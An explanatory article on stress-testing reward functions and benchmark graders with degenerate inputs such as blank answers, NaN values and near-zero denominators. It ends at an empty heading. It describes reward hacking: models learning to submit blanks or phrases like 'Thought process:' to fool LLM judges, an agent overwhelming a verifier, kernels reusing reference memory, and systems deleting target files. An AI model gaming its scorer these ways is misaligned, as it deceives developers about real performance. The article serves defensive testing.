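# Stress testing reward and evaluation code for degenerate inputs that optimizers exploit

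## How scoring code works and what a degenerate input is

A scorer is a program that takes another system's output and returns a number for how good it is. Examples include reward functions in machine learning, answer checkers for mathematics problems, quality metrics and the graders behind public benchmarks. AI developers use the scores to train models, choose among candidate answers and rank competitors. They rely on scorers because they are fast and cheap and need no human judge.

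Scorers take another system's output as their input and, like other programs, they have bugs. Some of the most serious bugs appear only on degenerate inputs, which are inputs at the edge of what the scorer's author had in mind, such as an empty list, a zero in a denominator, or an infinite value. A scorer can grade thousands of ordinary answers correctly and still give full marks to a blank one. Stress testing means feeding the scorer degenerate inputs on purpose, to try to find the flaws before an optimizer does.

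### From an output to a number

Most scorers work in five steps. The scorer parses the raw output, for instance by looking for the final answer in a page of reasoning. It matches each answer to its reference value, compares the two, and aggregates the comparisons, usually by averaging or counting. Then it returns one number, which in training is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Scorers for code replace the comparison with tests that run the submitted program, and some scorers use a language model to make the comparison.

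Each step can go wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) catalogues short, realistic mistakes, such as a mathematics checker that takes the first number anywhere in a response as the answer. A checker that compares answers as strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference.

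The reference can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of explaining why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, for which a program can compute the true score exactly. Dropping one important rule from the scorer's copy of the policy changed the decision in 10.1 percent of 124,416 possible situations. An auditor without the true policy could not have detected the error.

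A false positive is a wrong output that the scorer accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. False negatives withhold reward from good work, but the main worry with degenerate inputs is false positives, which reward bad work.

### A toy scorer with three flaws

Suppose a task asks for three numbers, and the right values are 10, 20 and 40. The scorer allows approximate answers. It computes the relative error of each answer against its target, averages over the items answered, and passes the output unless the average exceeds 5 percent. With NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays, this takes three lines. Here `p` holds the answers given and `t` the targets for those same items:

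```python
def reward(p, t):
    err = np.sum(np.abs(p - t) / np.abs(t)) / max(len(p), 1)
    return 0 if err > 0.05 else 1
```

| Answers | Relative errors | err | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 19, 41 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 12, 20, 40 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| none | none | 0 | 1 |
| 10 only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NaN, 500, −3 | NaN, 24, 1.075 | NaN | 1 |

The scorer treats the two complete numerical outputs as its author intended. The other three should fail, and all of them earn full marks.

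A blank output passes because the sum over no items is zero, and zero error counts as a perfect score. Using `max(len(p), 1)` is a sensible way to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives a blank output an average error of zero. An output that answers only one easy item passes because the average excludes skipped items. The output 12, 20, 40 fails, but it would pass without the 12.

The last row depends on how computers store numbers. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with an exponent and a limited number of digits (equivalent to about 16 decimal digits in the usual 64-bit format). Most results need rounding to fit. A result too large for the format, beyond about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, overflows and becomes a special value, infinity. Operations with no defined result, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, produce NaN, short for "not a number". Any sum that includes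 NaN is itself NaN, however wrong the two absurd answers beside it are. Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so the test `err > 0.05` is false and the code goes on to the branch that returns 1.

For ordinary numbers, "not greater than 0.05" and "at most 0.05" mean the same thing, so the line looks harmless on a first reading. A model can produce a NaN without any arithmetic by writing the letters "nan", which Python's `float()` converts to one. Removing the guard against division by zero would not stop blank outputs from passing. NumPy would then compute 0/0, issue a warning and return NaN, so the blank output would pass as a NaN instead.

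### Why a rare flaw matters once something optimizes the score

These problems cause harm mainly when the outputs come from an optimizer, meaning anything that repeatedly changes outputs to raise the score. They would do little harm if the scorer only graded people's honest attempts.

Reinforcement learning is one such process. In a widely used version for language models, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, the scorer marks each one, and the training algorithm computes an "advantage" for each response: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then updates the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group holds seven genuine attempts that fail and one blank answer that the scorer accepts, with a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.125 and the standard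 deviation about 0.33, so the blank answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each genuine attempt about −0.4. The update therefore pushes the model towards blank answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Evolutionary search can also exploit scoring code, without training a model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, asks a language model to write variations on the better ones, scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies, and builds the next generation from the high scorers. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was evaluators that checked only a discrete version of a global condition, such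 as a function being positive everywhere. *math discovery at scale*, an account of work with the same system, mentions degenerate solutions and overly forgiving scoring of approximate ones as ways the system reached high scores.

Leaderboard competitors, human or automated, optimize too. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied three competitions to write fast code for graphics processors, where entrants could read the evaluation code. Before the organizers added a defence, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) were hacks, compared with 0.37 percent afterwards.

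In ordinary use, a flaw that one output in ten thousand triggers moves the average score by at most 0.0001. An optimizer that tries ten thousand independent outputs has a 63 percent chance of triggering the flaw at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If it does, it keeps that output and produces more like it, so the error rate a tester measured beforehand no longer describes the outputs being scored.

This is also why the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Let r* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the scorer errs purely at random, with false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻. The expected reward is then ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*. Subtracting the group average cancels the first term and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, this factor is 0.7, so the model learns more slowly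 but in the right direction. If a blank answer always passes, however, the error is systematic, and a model can learn to produce blank answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in a scorer for decimal arithmetic. One version also accepted wrong answers whose relative error was below a threshold, using the same formula, |p − t|/|t|, as the toy scorer. By about step 50 of training, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward, and real accuracy stopped improving. Another version accepted any output containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation Python code with arbitrary numbers as its results, and accuracy ended near zero. Training could collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. But when a trigger was rare at the start and tended to occur with wrong answers, the model usually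 produced it less and less, and the flaw had no effect.

Those errors were planted deliberately. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a case that arose naturally. During reinforcement learning against the benchmark's own verifier, an agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These strings overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking and produced false positives.

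The best counterevidence comes from Zhang (2026), who in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained small code models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on short Python exercises. Each exercise had only about three tests, which let many wrong programs pass. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps. Weak tests inflated the main model's training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks it scored only 0.20 points below an otherwise identical model trained on far more thorough tests. One plausible reason is that the false positives were varied, unintentional mistakes that each passed on its own task, so there was no single trick to learn. In contrast, a blank answer or a NaN passes the toy scorer on every task. The models were also weak optimizers by current standards, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that a better algorithm can exploit a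 slight error in the specification that a poorer one would never find.

### Three kinds of fault

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. In an example that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy score as hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. The toy scorer meets that definition because it ranks a blank page above 12, 20, 40. The paper also proves that, over all randomized policies, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as the true objective does or one of the two scores is constant.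 So no amount of testing is likely to make a practical scorer unhackable in this strict sense, but testing can remove exploits that are easy to reach.

A high score for bad work can come from three different places.

The objective may be wrong even when the code carries it out perfectly. This is true of the block-stacking reward and of one of the scorers that Arunkumar and colleagues built, which gave credit to an explanation if the factors it cited were enough to determine the decision. The scorer did not penalize citing extra factors, so models learned to add them. The score ended at 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

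The objective may also be sound but implemented incorrectly, as when the code unintentionally treats NaN as a small error. Stress testing with degenerate inputs mainly finds this kind of fault, because testers can compare what the code does with what it was clearly intended to do.

Tampering differs from the other two faults in that the optimizer changes the scorer or its surroundings, rather than just finding an output that the intact scorer misjudges. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary program-repair system that scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and its peers then received perfect scores. The main defence is to deny candidates access to the target files.

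These categories are not always distinct. In the toy scorer, the same line of code, "average over answered items", could be a faithful version of a bad objective, if the author wanted accuracy on attempted items only, or a faulty version of a good one, if the author wanted all three numbers and forgot about skipping. Lehman and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous case, in which the repair system "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests scored as not out of order. They file it under misspecified objectives, but a programmer might as easily call it a missing check. Deleting the files worked only because the test code gave full marks when its targets were missing, so that tampering relied on an error-handling bug. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise". The most important thing for a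 tester is whether someone can say in advance what the scorer should return.

Two established techniques from software testing build on such statements. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated or mutated inputs and checks for failures. Property-based testing uses a property, which is a statement that must hold for every input, such as "an empty answer never passes". It generates inputs to find one that violates the property, then shrinks that input to a minimal example. Both techniques need a test oracle, which decides whether a test's result is right. A crash is easy to recognize as a failure, but none of the toy scorer's three flaws causes one. The scorer returns a valid 1 instead, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would report nothing.

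## Checking what empty, partial and do-nothing answers score

The easiest way to stress test a scorer is to submit a few answers that plainly deserve no credit and record what each one scores. This takes minutes and has exposed errors in widely used benchmarks.

### Worthless submissions to try first

Four kinds of submission cover most cases. An empty submission can be an empty string, an empty file or an agent that stops without acting. A constant submission gives the same answer to every question. A single character, such as a colon, gets past scorers that reject an empty string and check little else. The fourth kind lists every possible answer, so that the scorer will find the correct one among them.

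The toy scorer gives a blank output full marks but rejects constants. The best constant, 10, has an average relative error of 0.417 against the targets 10, 20 and 40. A colon makes Python's `float()` raise an error, so the reward depends on how the surrounding code handles errors. If that code drops unreadable answers, an output containing only colons is treated as blank and gets full marks. Testers should therefore run these outputs through the whole pipeline, including the error handling.

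A constant answer is more likely to pass when the right answer hardly varies. KernelBench is a benchmark for writing kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each submitted kernel with a reference on random inputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that some of KernelBench's functions are insensitive to those inputs. One example is relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x below 2. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns zeros passes.

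When the task is to improve something, the do-nothing answer is the original, returned unchanged. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite programs as faster kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over the original, so a copy of the original, with a speedup of 1, earned 1.3. In early experiments, a smaller model did copy the original. Genuine attempts earned less, since even the finished model averaged a speedup of only 0.40 per run on new tasks, counting runs without a correct kernel as zero. The team responded by giving no reward to any submission that called the original's ready-made functions.

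### When there is nothing to check

In logic, a statement about every member of a set is true if the set is empty, which is called vacuous truth. "All tests passed" is true of a program that has no tests, and Python's `all([])` returns `True`. The convention makes sense because if a list of tests is split into two parts, the whole list should pass exactly when both parts pass. For that rule to hold when one part is empty, the empty part has to count as a pass.

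The convention causes trouble in a scorer because the output often determines how many things there are to check. That is how the "repaired" sorting program in the previous section passed. The tests, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory used to evaluate an evolutionary repair system called GenProg, measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. In Python, such a test might look like this:

```python
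all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The code compares each number with the next. An empty list or a list with one number has no neighbouring pairs, so it passes. A sound test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

Resource limits have a similar weakness, because a program that does nothing uses very little. Lehman and colleagues describe another GenProg project in which the scorer capped the processor time a program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever and so never reached the cap.

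An output can also be valid in form but have no content. FieldWorkArena, a benchmark in which agents detect and document problems such as safety hazards in factories and shops, had a validator that accepted an empty JSON object, `{}`. A Berkeley team reported this in an audit of eight benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, writes that the team's automated agent scored 100 percent on six of them without solving a task.

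Engineers who verify hardware designs have long had to deal with vacuous passes. They use model checkers, programs that test whether a property holds for every possible behaviour of a design. Suppose the property is "every request eventually gets a reply". If a wiring mistake prevents requests from ever occurring, the design satisfies the property but is useless. Verification tools therefore offer a vacuity check, which replaces part of a property that passed with something impossible and tests it again. If "every request is followed by something impossible" also holds, then no request ever occurs and the first pass was vacuous. Some tools also look for a witness, an example run where a request occurs and gets its reply.

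Both ideas work for scorers. A tester can replace the comparison inside the scorer with one that always fails and resubmit the output. If the output still passes, the scorer never compared anything. For example, with `a <= b` replaced by `False`, the sorting test still accepts the empty list but rejects every list of two or more numbers. Instead of a witness, the scorer can return the number of comparisons it made, and the surrounding code can reject any pass with zero comparisons.

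### When the right answer is there from the start

τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them where company policy allows. The original release had 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks that the agent's messages contain certain text.

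Zhu and colleagues gave it two worthless agents:

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 35 percent on the airline tasks, less than either of them.

The do-nothing agent passed because some customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. These tasks also required no particular text, so the text check had nothing to test and passed automatically. The database check did compare two databases and found them identical, but the goal had already been met before the agent started. A tester can find this flaw by grading the starting state before any agent runs, but not by replacing the comparison with one that always fails.

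The agent that output everything passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks because the required text was a short string such as "4" or was copied word for word from the database. The grader only checked whether that text appeared somewhere in the agent's messages, so a dump of all the data was bound to include it.

τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An inconsistent agent's score falls as k rises, but the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time and stays at 38 percent. It therefore looks better the more strictly the benchmark measures reliability.

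Later versions apparently kept this rule, though they changed much else. *τ²-bench* (2025) added a telecom domain. According to Inspect Evals, an agent there has to make all the required tool calls correctly and reach the desired end state, so a do-nothing agent fails any task that requires at least one call. Sierra, which created τ-bench, reports in *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* that it also audited the simulated customers and fixed faults such as conversations that ended too early. But for airline and retail tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still defines success by the same two checks, the database and the information conveyed.

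The next version came out in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, and tighter grading criteria, in all three domains. It gives no do-nothing score, so we can't tell how far the 38 percent has fallen. On Princeton University's agent leaderboard, the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out. That removes wrong answer keys, but a task with a correct answer key can still give credit to an agent that does nothing.

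KernelBench's harness, the code that runs and checks submissions, ran the reference program, which produces the correct answer, immediately before the submitted kernel. Baronio and colleagues found that the kernel's output could reuse the memory that held the reference's result. If a kernel correctly computed half of its output and never wrote to the rest, the other half still contained the reference's numbers, and the whole output matched. By the same logic, a kernel that wrote nothing should have passed.

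The team fixed this by running the submitted kernel before the reference. Filling the output memory with NaN beforehand also helps, because any part the kernel skips is then visibly wrong. This only works if the comparison rejects NaN, and the toy scorer's comparison does not.

### Near-empty replies to learned scorers

In all these cases, someone could have found the fault by reading the code. If the scorer is a trained model, there is no faulty line to find, so testers have to measure how it responds.

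A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to discover that a language-model judge can accept responses that contain no answer, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and its YES or NO output determined the reward. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases like "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted.

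The team then tried ten near-empty replies on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The replies were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contained an answer, so every YES was a false positive. These are some of the false-positive rates, in percent, on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems:

| Judge | Blank space | "." | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
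|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.4 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0 | 78.6 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8 | 1.3 | 55.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 57.7 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 35.9 |
| GPT-o1 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

Testing a judge with one near-empty reply is not enough, because results vary with both the reply and the questions. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space two-thirds of the time but almost never accepted a full stop. Claude-4-Sonnet accepted the blank space on 57.7 percent of the MATH problems but on none of the questions in a broader set covering many subjects. All of these judges are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Larger judges are not necessarily more reliable, since within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted more near-empty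 replies than those with 7 or 14 billion.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, the usual way to validate it, would have missed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Yet it accepted near-empty replies 66.8 percent of the time, averaged over all ten replies and five sets of questions. The 500 responses were a model's attempts to answer, so they presumably included few blanks.

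Asking judges to reason before deciding and taking the majority of five verdicts can make the problem worse. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the false-positive rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Hiding the question from the judge cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate on GSM8K from 87.6 percent to zero, possibly because a judge that sees the question tends to solve it and then grade its own solution. On more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

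The most reliable remedy was to train the judge on near-empty answers. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten replies 0.1 percent of the time overall, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90.

Metrics that give graded scores rather than pass or fail can also score empty answers too high. COMET is a neural network that scores translations, trained on human ratings. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, used it to score files of empty lines in four language directions. The average scores ranged from 0.335 to 0.392, compared with 0.803 to 0.862 for a real translation system. Older metrics that count matching words or characters give an empty translation a very low score because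 it has nothing in common with the reference. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations.

This reduces the penalty for missing work. On Chinese-to-English translation, the real system averaged 0.803 and the empty file 0.374. If the system left a random tenth of its lines blank, its average would fall by about 0.043, when it should fall by 0.080. In a reference-free version of COMET, 8 of 550 German-to-English translations scored lower than a blank line would have. Developers also use COMET to choose among candidate translations, and in those eight cases it would have ranked the blank above the translation. Zouhar and colleagues recommend scoring every empty translation as zero before averaging.

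### When doing nothing is right

A rule that fails every blank answer would be wrong for some tasks. Sorting an empty list should return an empty list, and searching for records that do not exist should return none. An airline customer with a non-refundable ticket should not get a refund, so an agent that leaves the booking alone has at least done no damage.

The τ-bench tasks that the do-nothing agent passes can reveal a serious fault in other agents, and deleting those tasks would hide it. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists one agent, based on DeepSeek R1, at 10 percent, or 5 of 50 tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 19. If the leaderboard uses the original tasks and grading, the DeepSeek R1 agent failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, most likely because it changed records it should have left alone.

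A null agent, one that does nothing useful, may therefore legitimately score above zero. Readers need to know that score, and the benchmark's designers need to subtract it or change the benchmark so that a null agent scores zero. Subtraction is common for multiple-choice tests. If s is an agent's score and s₀ the null agent's, the adjusted score is (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), which is 0 for the null agent and 1 for a perfect one. With s₀ at 0.38, the GPT-4o agent's 0.35 becomes about −0.05.

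That formula suits lucky guesses better than τ-bench, because it assumes that a real agent gets the null agent's passes without solving the tasks, and the DeepSeek agent shows that this can be false. Zhu and colleagues say that the flaw makes τ-bench overestimate performance by 38 percent, which is true of an agent that does nothing. But an agent that looked up every ticket and refused for the right reasons passed those tasks legitimately, so its score is not inflated. Reporting one score for the tasks that the null agent passes and another for the rest is more informative.

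Changing the grader so that the null agent scores zero takes more work. The grader can require evidence that the agent understood the request, such as a message explaining that the ticket is non-refundable, but it may then fail a good agent that explains itself in words the grader does not expect. The test set can also pair each request the agent should refuse with an almost identical one it should grant, and the grader can give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always complies then scores zero.

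Reporting a null agent's score is easy, but few benchmarks did so. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA got credit for it, and that was for including a search engine as a simple baseline. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4 percent of tasks, partly because a language-model judge accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

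A scorer that gives zero for doing nothing may still reward behaviour that is almost as useless. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve simulated creatures that jump. The first scorer measured the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. The researcher then changed the scorer to measure how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, which gives a motionless tower almost nothing. Evolution produced a tall pole with a heavy top that kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first. Its foot swung high into the air as it fell, and it scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers.

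## Checking ratios whose denominator can approach zero

A ratio can grow without limit as its denominator approaches zero, so a tiny change in an output can turn an ordinary score into an enormous one. Testers should list every division in the scorer and identify who controls each denominator. Divisions are easy to overlook in averages, which divide by the number of items, and in standardized scores, which divide by a standard deviation. The list should also include logarithms, because their magnitude grows without limit as their input approaches zero.

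The toy scorer divides each error by the target, which the task's author chose, and divides the total error by the number of items answered, which depends on the output. Blank and partial outputs passed because of the second division. An optimizer can push a denominator towards zero when the output determines it.

### When the output sets the denominator

Suppose a scorer for investment strategies divides gain by risk. To avoid dividing by zero, the programmer adds a tiny constant, ε = 10⁻⁸, to the denominator and computes gain/(risk + ε). A strategy that gains 0.02 at a risk of 0.01 scores about 2, but one that gains only 0.0001 at zero risk scores 10,000, because the denominator is then just ε and every 10⁻⁸ of gain adds a point.

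Programmers usually fix this by increasing ε, capping the score (clipping) or setting a minimum denominator. The table shows how each fix affects these two strategies and a sound low-risk strategy that gains 0.01 at a risk of 0.002.

| Scorer | Gain 0.02, risk 0.01 | Gain 0.0001, risk 0 | Gain 0.01, risk 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain/(risk + 10⁻⁸) | 2.00 | 10,000 | 5.00 |
| gain/(risk + 0.01) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
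| gain/(risk + 10⁻⁸), capped at 5 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| gain/max(risk, 0.005) | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The larger ε removes the exploit but distorts every score, and here it puts the sound low-risk strategy behind the riskier one. Adding any ε is also safe only if the denominator is never negative, because a denominator of −ε would become zero. The cap doesn't change ordinary scores, but the nearly worthless strategy still ties for first place. The minimum denominator gives that strategy a score of 0.02 and only affects risks below 0.005, but it treats them all as equal. It is usually the best of the three if the tester knows roughly how small a legitimate denominator can be.

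Trading contests have had this problem with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of its returns). Quantopian, a company that let amateurs write trading algorithms, ran regular contests. *Mystery at Contest 34/35...Case of Flawed Scoring System*, a post on its forum, describes an entry that led for a couple of weeks with an annual return of 0.0003249 percent and a volatility of 0.00009459 percent. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.486 because Quantopian's formula left out the risk-free rate. Subtracting the rate given in the post, about 1.05 percent, would have made the ratio about −11,000.

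The ratio was only part of the entry's advantage. The contest combined several measures, and the entry apparently ranked 300th on returns and 31st on Sharpe ratio, but first on volatility, largest loss from a peak and independence from the market. A strategy that does almost nothing scores well on those three measures. The entry later disappeared from the leaderboard, and the post's author received indirect confirmation that Quantopian had disqualified it.

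The replacement rules, announced in Quantopian's *A New Contest is Coming*, divided each day's return by recent volatility and required entrants to keep at least 0.8 times their capital invested. The scoring code set a minimum volatility of 2 percent. With that minimum, the old leader would have earned about 0.00016 points a year. Because of a bug, an early version of the code computed volatility over the whole test period instead of the last 63 trading days.

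The 2 percent minimum could also discourage low-volatility strategies. In *Tearsheet*, another forum thread, a contestant hesitated to enter one spread over about 800 stocks because the minimum would hold down its score. Another member suggested concentrating the strategy until its volatility was just above 2 percent. The contestant had already entered a version with about 400 stocks, which had a lower Sharpe ratio.

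Duke University's 2022 FinTech Trading Competition also ranked entrants by Sharpe ratio. Pratt School of Engineering's *Early Standings in FinTech Trading Competition* (2022) quotes a contestant, Tanner Hoke, who tried to make the ratio's denominator, volatility, "close to zero" and warned that the strategy might fail "somewhat catastrophically". By late February his ratio had dropped to 0.44, while a rival with a similar plan led with 16.78. According to Pratt's *And the winners of the 2022 Duke FinTech Trading Competition are…* (2022), the two still finished first and second, with returns of only about 2 percent a year. The trader with the highest return, 1.57 percent per trading day, won no prize. Nobody broke a rule, and the organizers praised the two winners for keeping volatility near zero in a turbulent market, though they also said that their scoring rewarded large returns for a given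 level of risk.

A different formula can avoid the problem. The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with a metric that BulletTech (2021) reproduces. If pᵢ is the return on day i and n is the number of days, the metric first computes

t = (Σpᵢ / √Σpᵢ²) × √(250/n).

The denominator of the ratio t measures the size of the returns, unlike the Sharpe ratio's, which measures their variation. Any constant positive daily return therefore gives a t of √250, or about 15.8, however small the return is, and no other pattern gives more. The metric then limits t to between 0 and 6 and multiplies it by the total return, so an entry that earns almost nothing scores almost nothing. An entry that never trades still produces 0/0, so the code needs a separate rule for that case.

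Smoothing limits extreme values more gradually than clipping does. In Napoleon X's contest *Prediction of Sharpe ratio for blends of quantitative strategies* (2019), the organizers modified the Sharpe ratio to avoid dividing by near-zero volatility. Before comparing predictions with true values, they also passed both through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens extremes.

### Overlap scores when there is nothing to find

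In medical image segmentation, software marks which pixels of a scan belong to a structure such as a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, 2|A∩B|/(|A|+|B|), where A is the region an expert marked and B is the region the software marked. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The F1 score, common in classification and search, is the same formula applied to sets of items.

If the scan contains no tumour and the software marks none, both regions are empty and the score is 0/0, so the formula does not define a score for this correct result. If the software marks even one pixel on such a scan, the score is 0.

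Software packages disagree about the value of the Dice score when both regions are empty, which makes it 0/0. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, gave two empty regions to 11 open-source tools. Six returned a Dice score of 1. The other five returned 0, NaN, infinity, an error message and an empty string. They also tested the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines, so 0 is perfect. One tool, seg-metrics, returned 0 even when only one of the regions was empty, so software that marked nothing on a scan with a tumour would get a perfect distance.

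The choice can decide who wins. Suppose three teams process four scans, two with tumours and two without. Team A scores 0.60 on both tumours and correctly leaves both healthy scans blank. Team B scores 0.94 on both tumours, leaves one healthy scan blank and raises a false alarm on the other. Team C scores 0.98 on both tumours but raises false alarms on both healthy scans. Their average scores depend on how the scorer treats a correct blank:

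| Correct blank | Team A | Team B | Team C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.49 | C |
| Counts as 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.49 | A |
| Skipped | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | B |

Scoring a correct blank as 0 treats it like a false alarm. If the scorer skips it, the teams' averages cover different sets of scans, with two for A, three for B and four for C. If the scorer drops the healthy scans for every team, C wins again and its false alarms don't lower its score.

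*Metrics reloaded* (2022), guidelines from a large group of imaging researchers, recommends setting precision (the share of detections that are correct) and the F-score to 1 when object detection is scored image by image and both the reference and prediction are empty. Other undefined values are left out of the average. If the reference is empty but the prediction contains an object, precision is 0, and recall (the share of real objects found) is undefined and therefore left out. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) says that each use case needs its own strategy for undefined values.

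Scoring a correct blank prediction as 1 is sensible but exploitable. BraTS, a yearly contest in segmenting brain tumours, used this rule in 2020. If a patient had no enhancing tumour (the part that lights up with a contrast agent), a blank prediction received a Dice score of 1, and a prediction with even one false pixel received 0. Isensee, Jäger and colleagues, who won the contest, wrote in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2020) that this "can be exploited". Whenever their software predicted only a small amount of enhancing tumour, they relabelled it as dead tissue, so that it still counted towards the tumour's core.

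Let q be the probability that the patient has no enhancing tumour, and D the Dice score the prediction would earn if there is one. Deleting the prediction gains 1 with probability q and loses D with probability 1 − q, so it raises the expected score when q > D/(1 + D). If D is 0.5, the threshold is one third, so deletion can raise the expected score even when a tumour is more likely than not.

Removing specks that are probably noise is also ordinary good practice. Isensee and colleagues applied it to every model they compared, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the win. They acknowledged that it removes some real tumour. Another BraTS team tried the same step and found no threshold that helped, as it improved the results for some patients and worsened them for others (*MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures*, 2020).

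BraTS also had to choose a worst value for a version of the Hausdorff distance that ignores the most extreme 5 percent of distances. The newer tool presented in *MeshMetrics* (2025) uses infinity when exactly one region is empty, but a single infinity makes the whole average infinite. BraTS used 373.13 millimetres, which is finite but far larger than most of the distances it is averaged with. For enhancing tumour in the validation set, 90 percent of Isensee and colleagues' distances were at most 11.32 millimetres. If a patient had no enhancing tumour, deleting one false speck could lower the average across the 125 validation patients by about 3 millimetres.

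### Leaving out the worst cases

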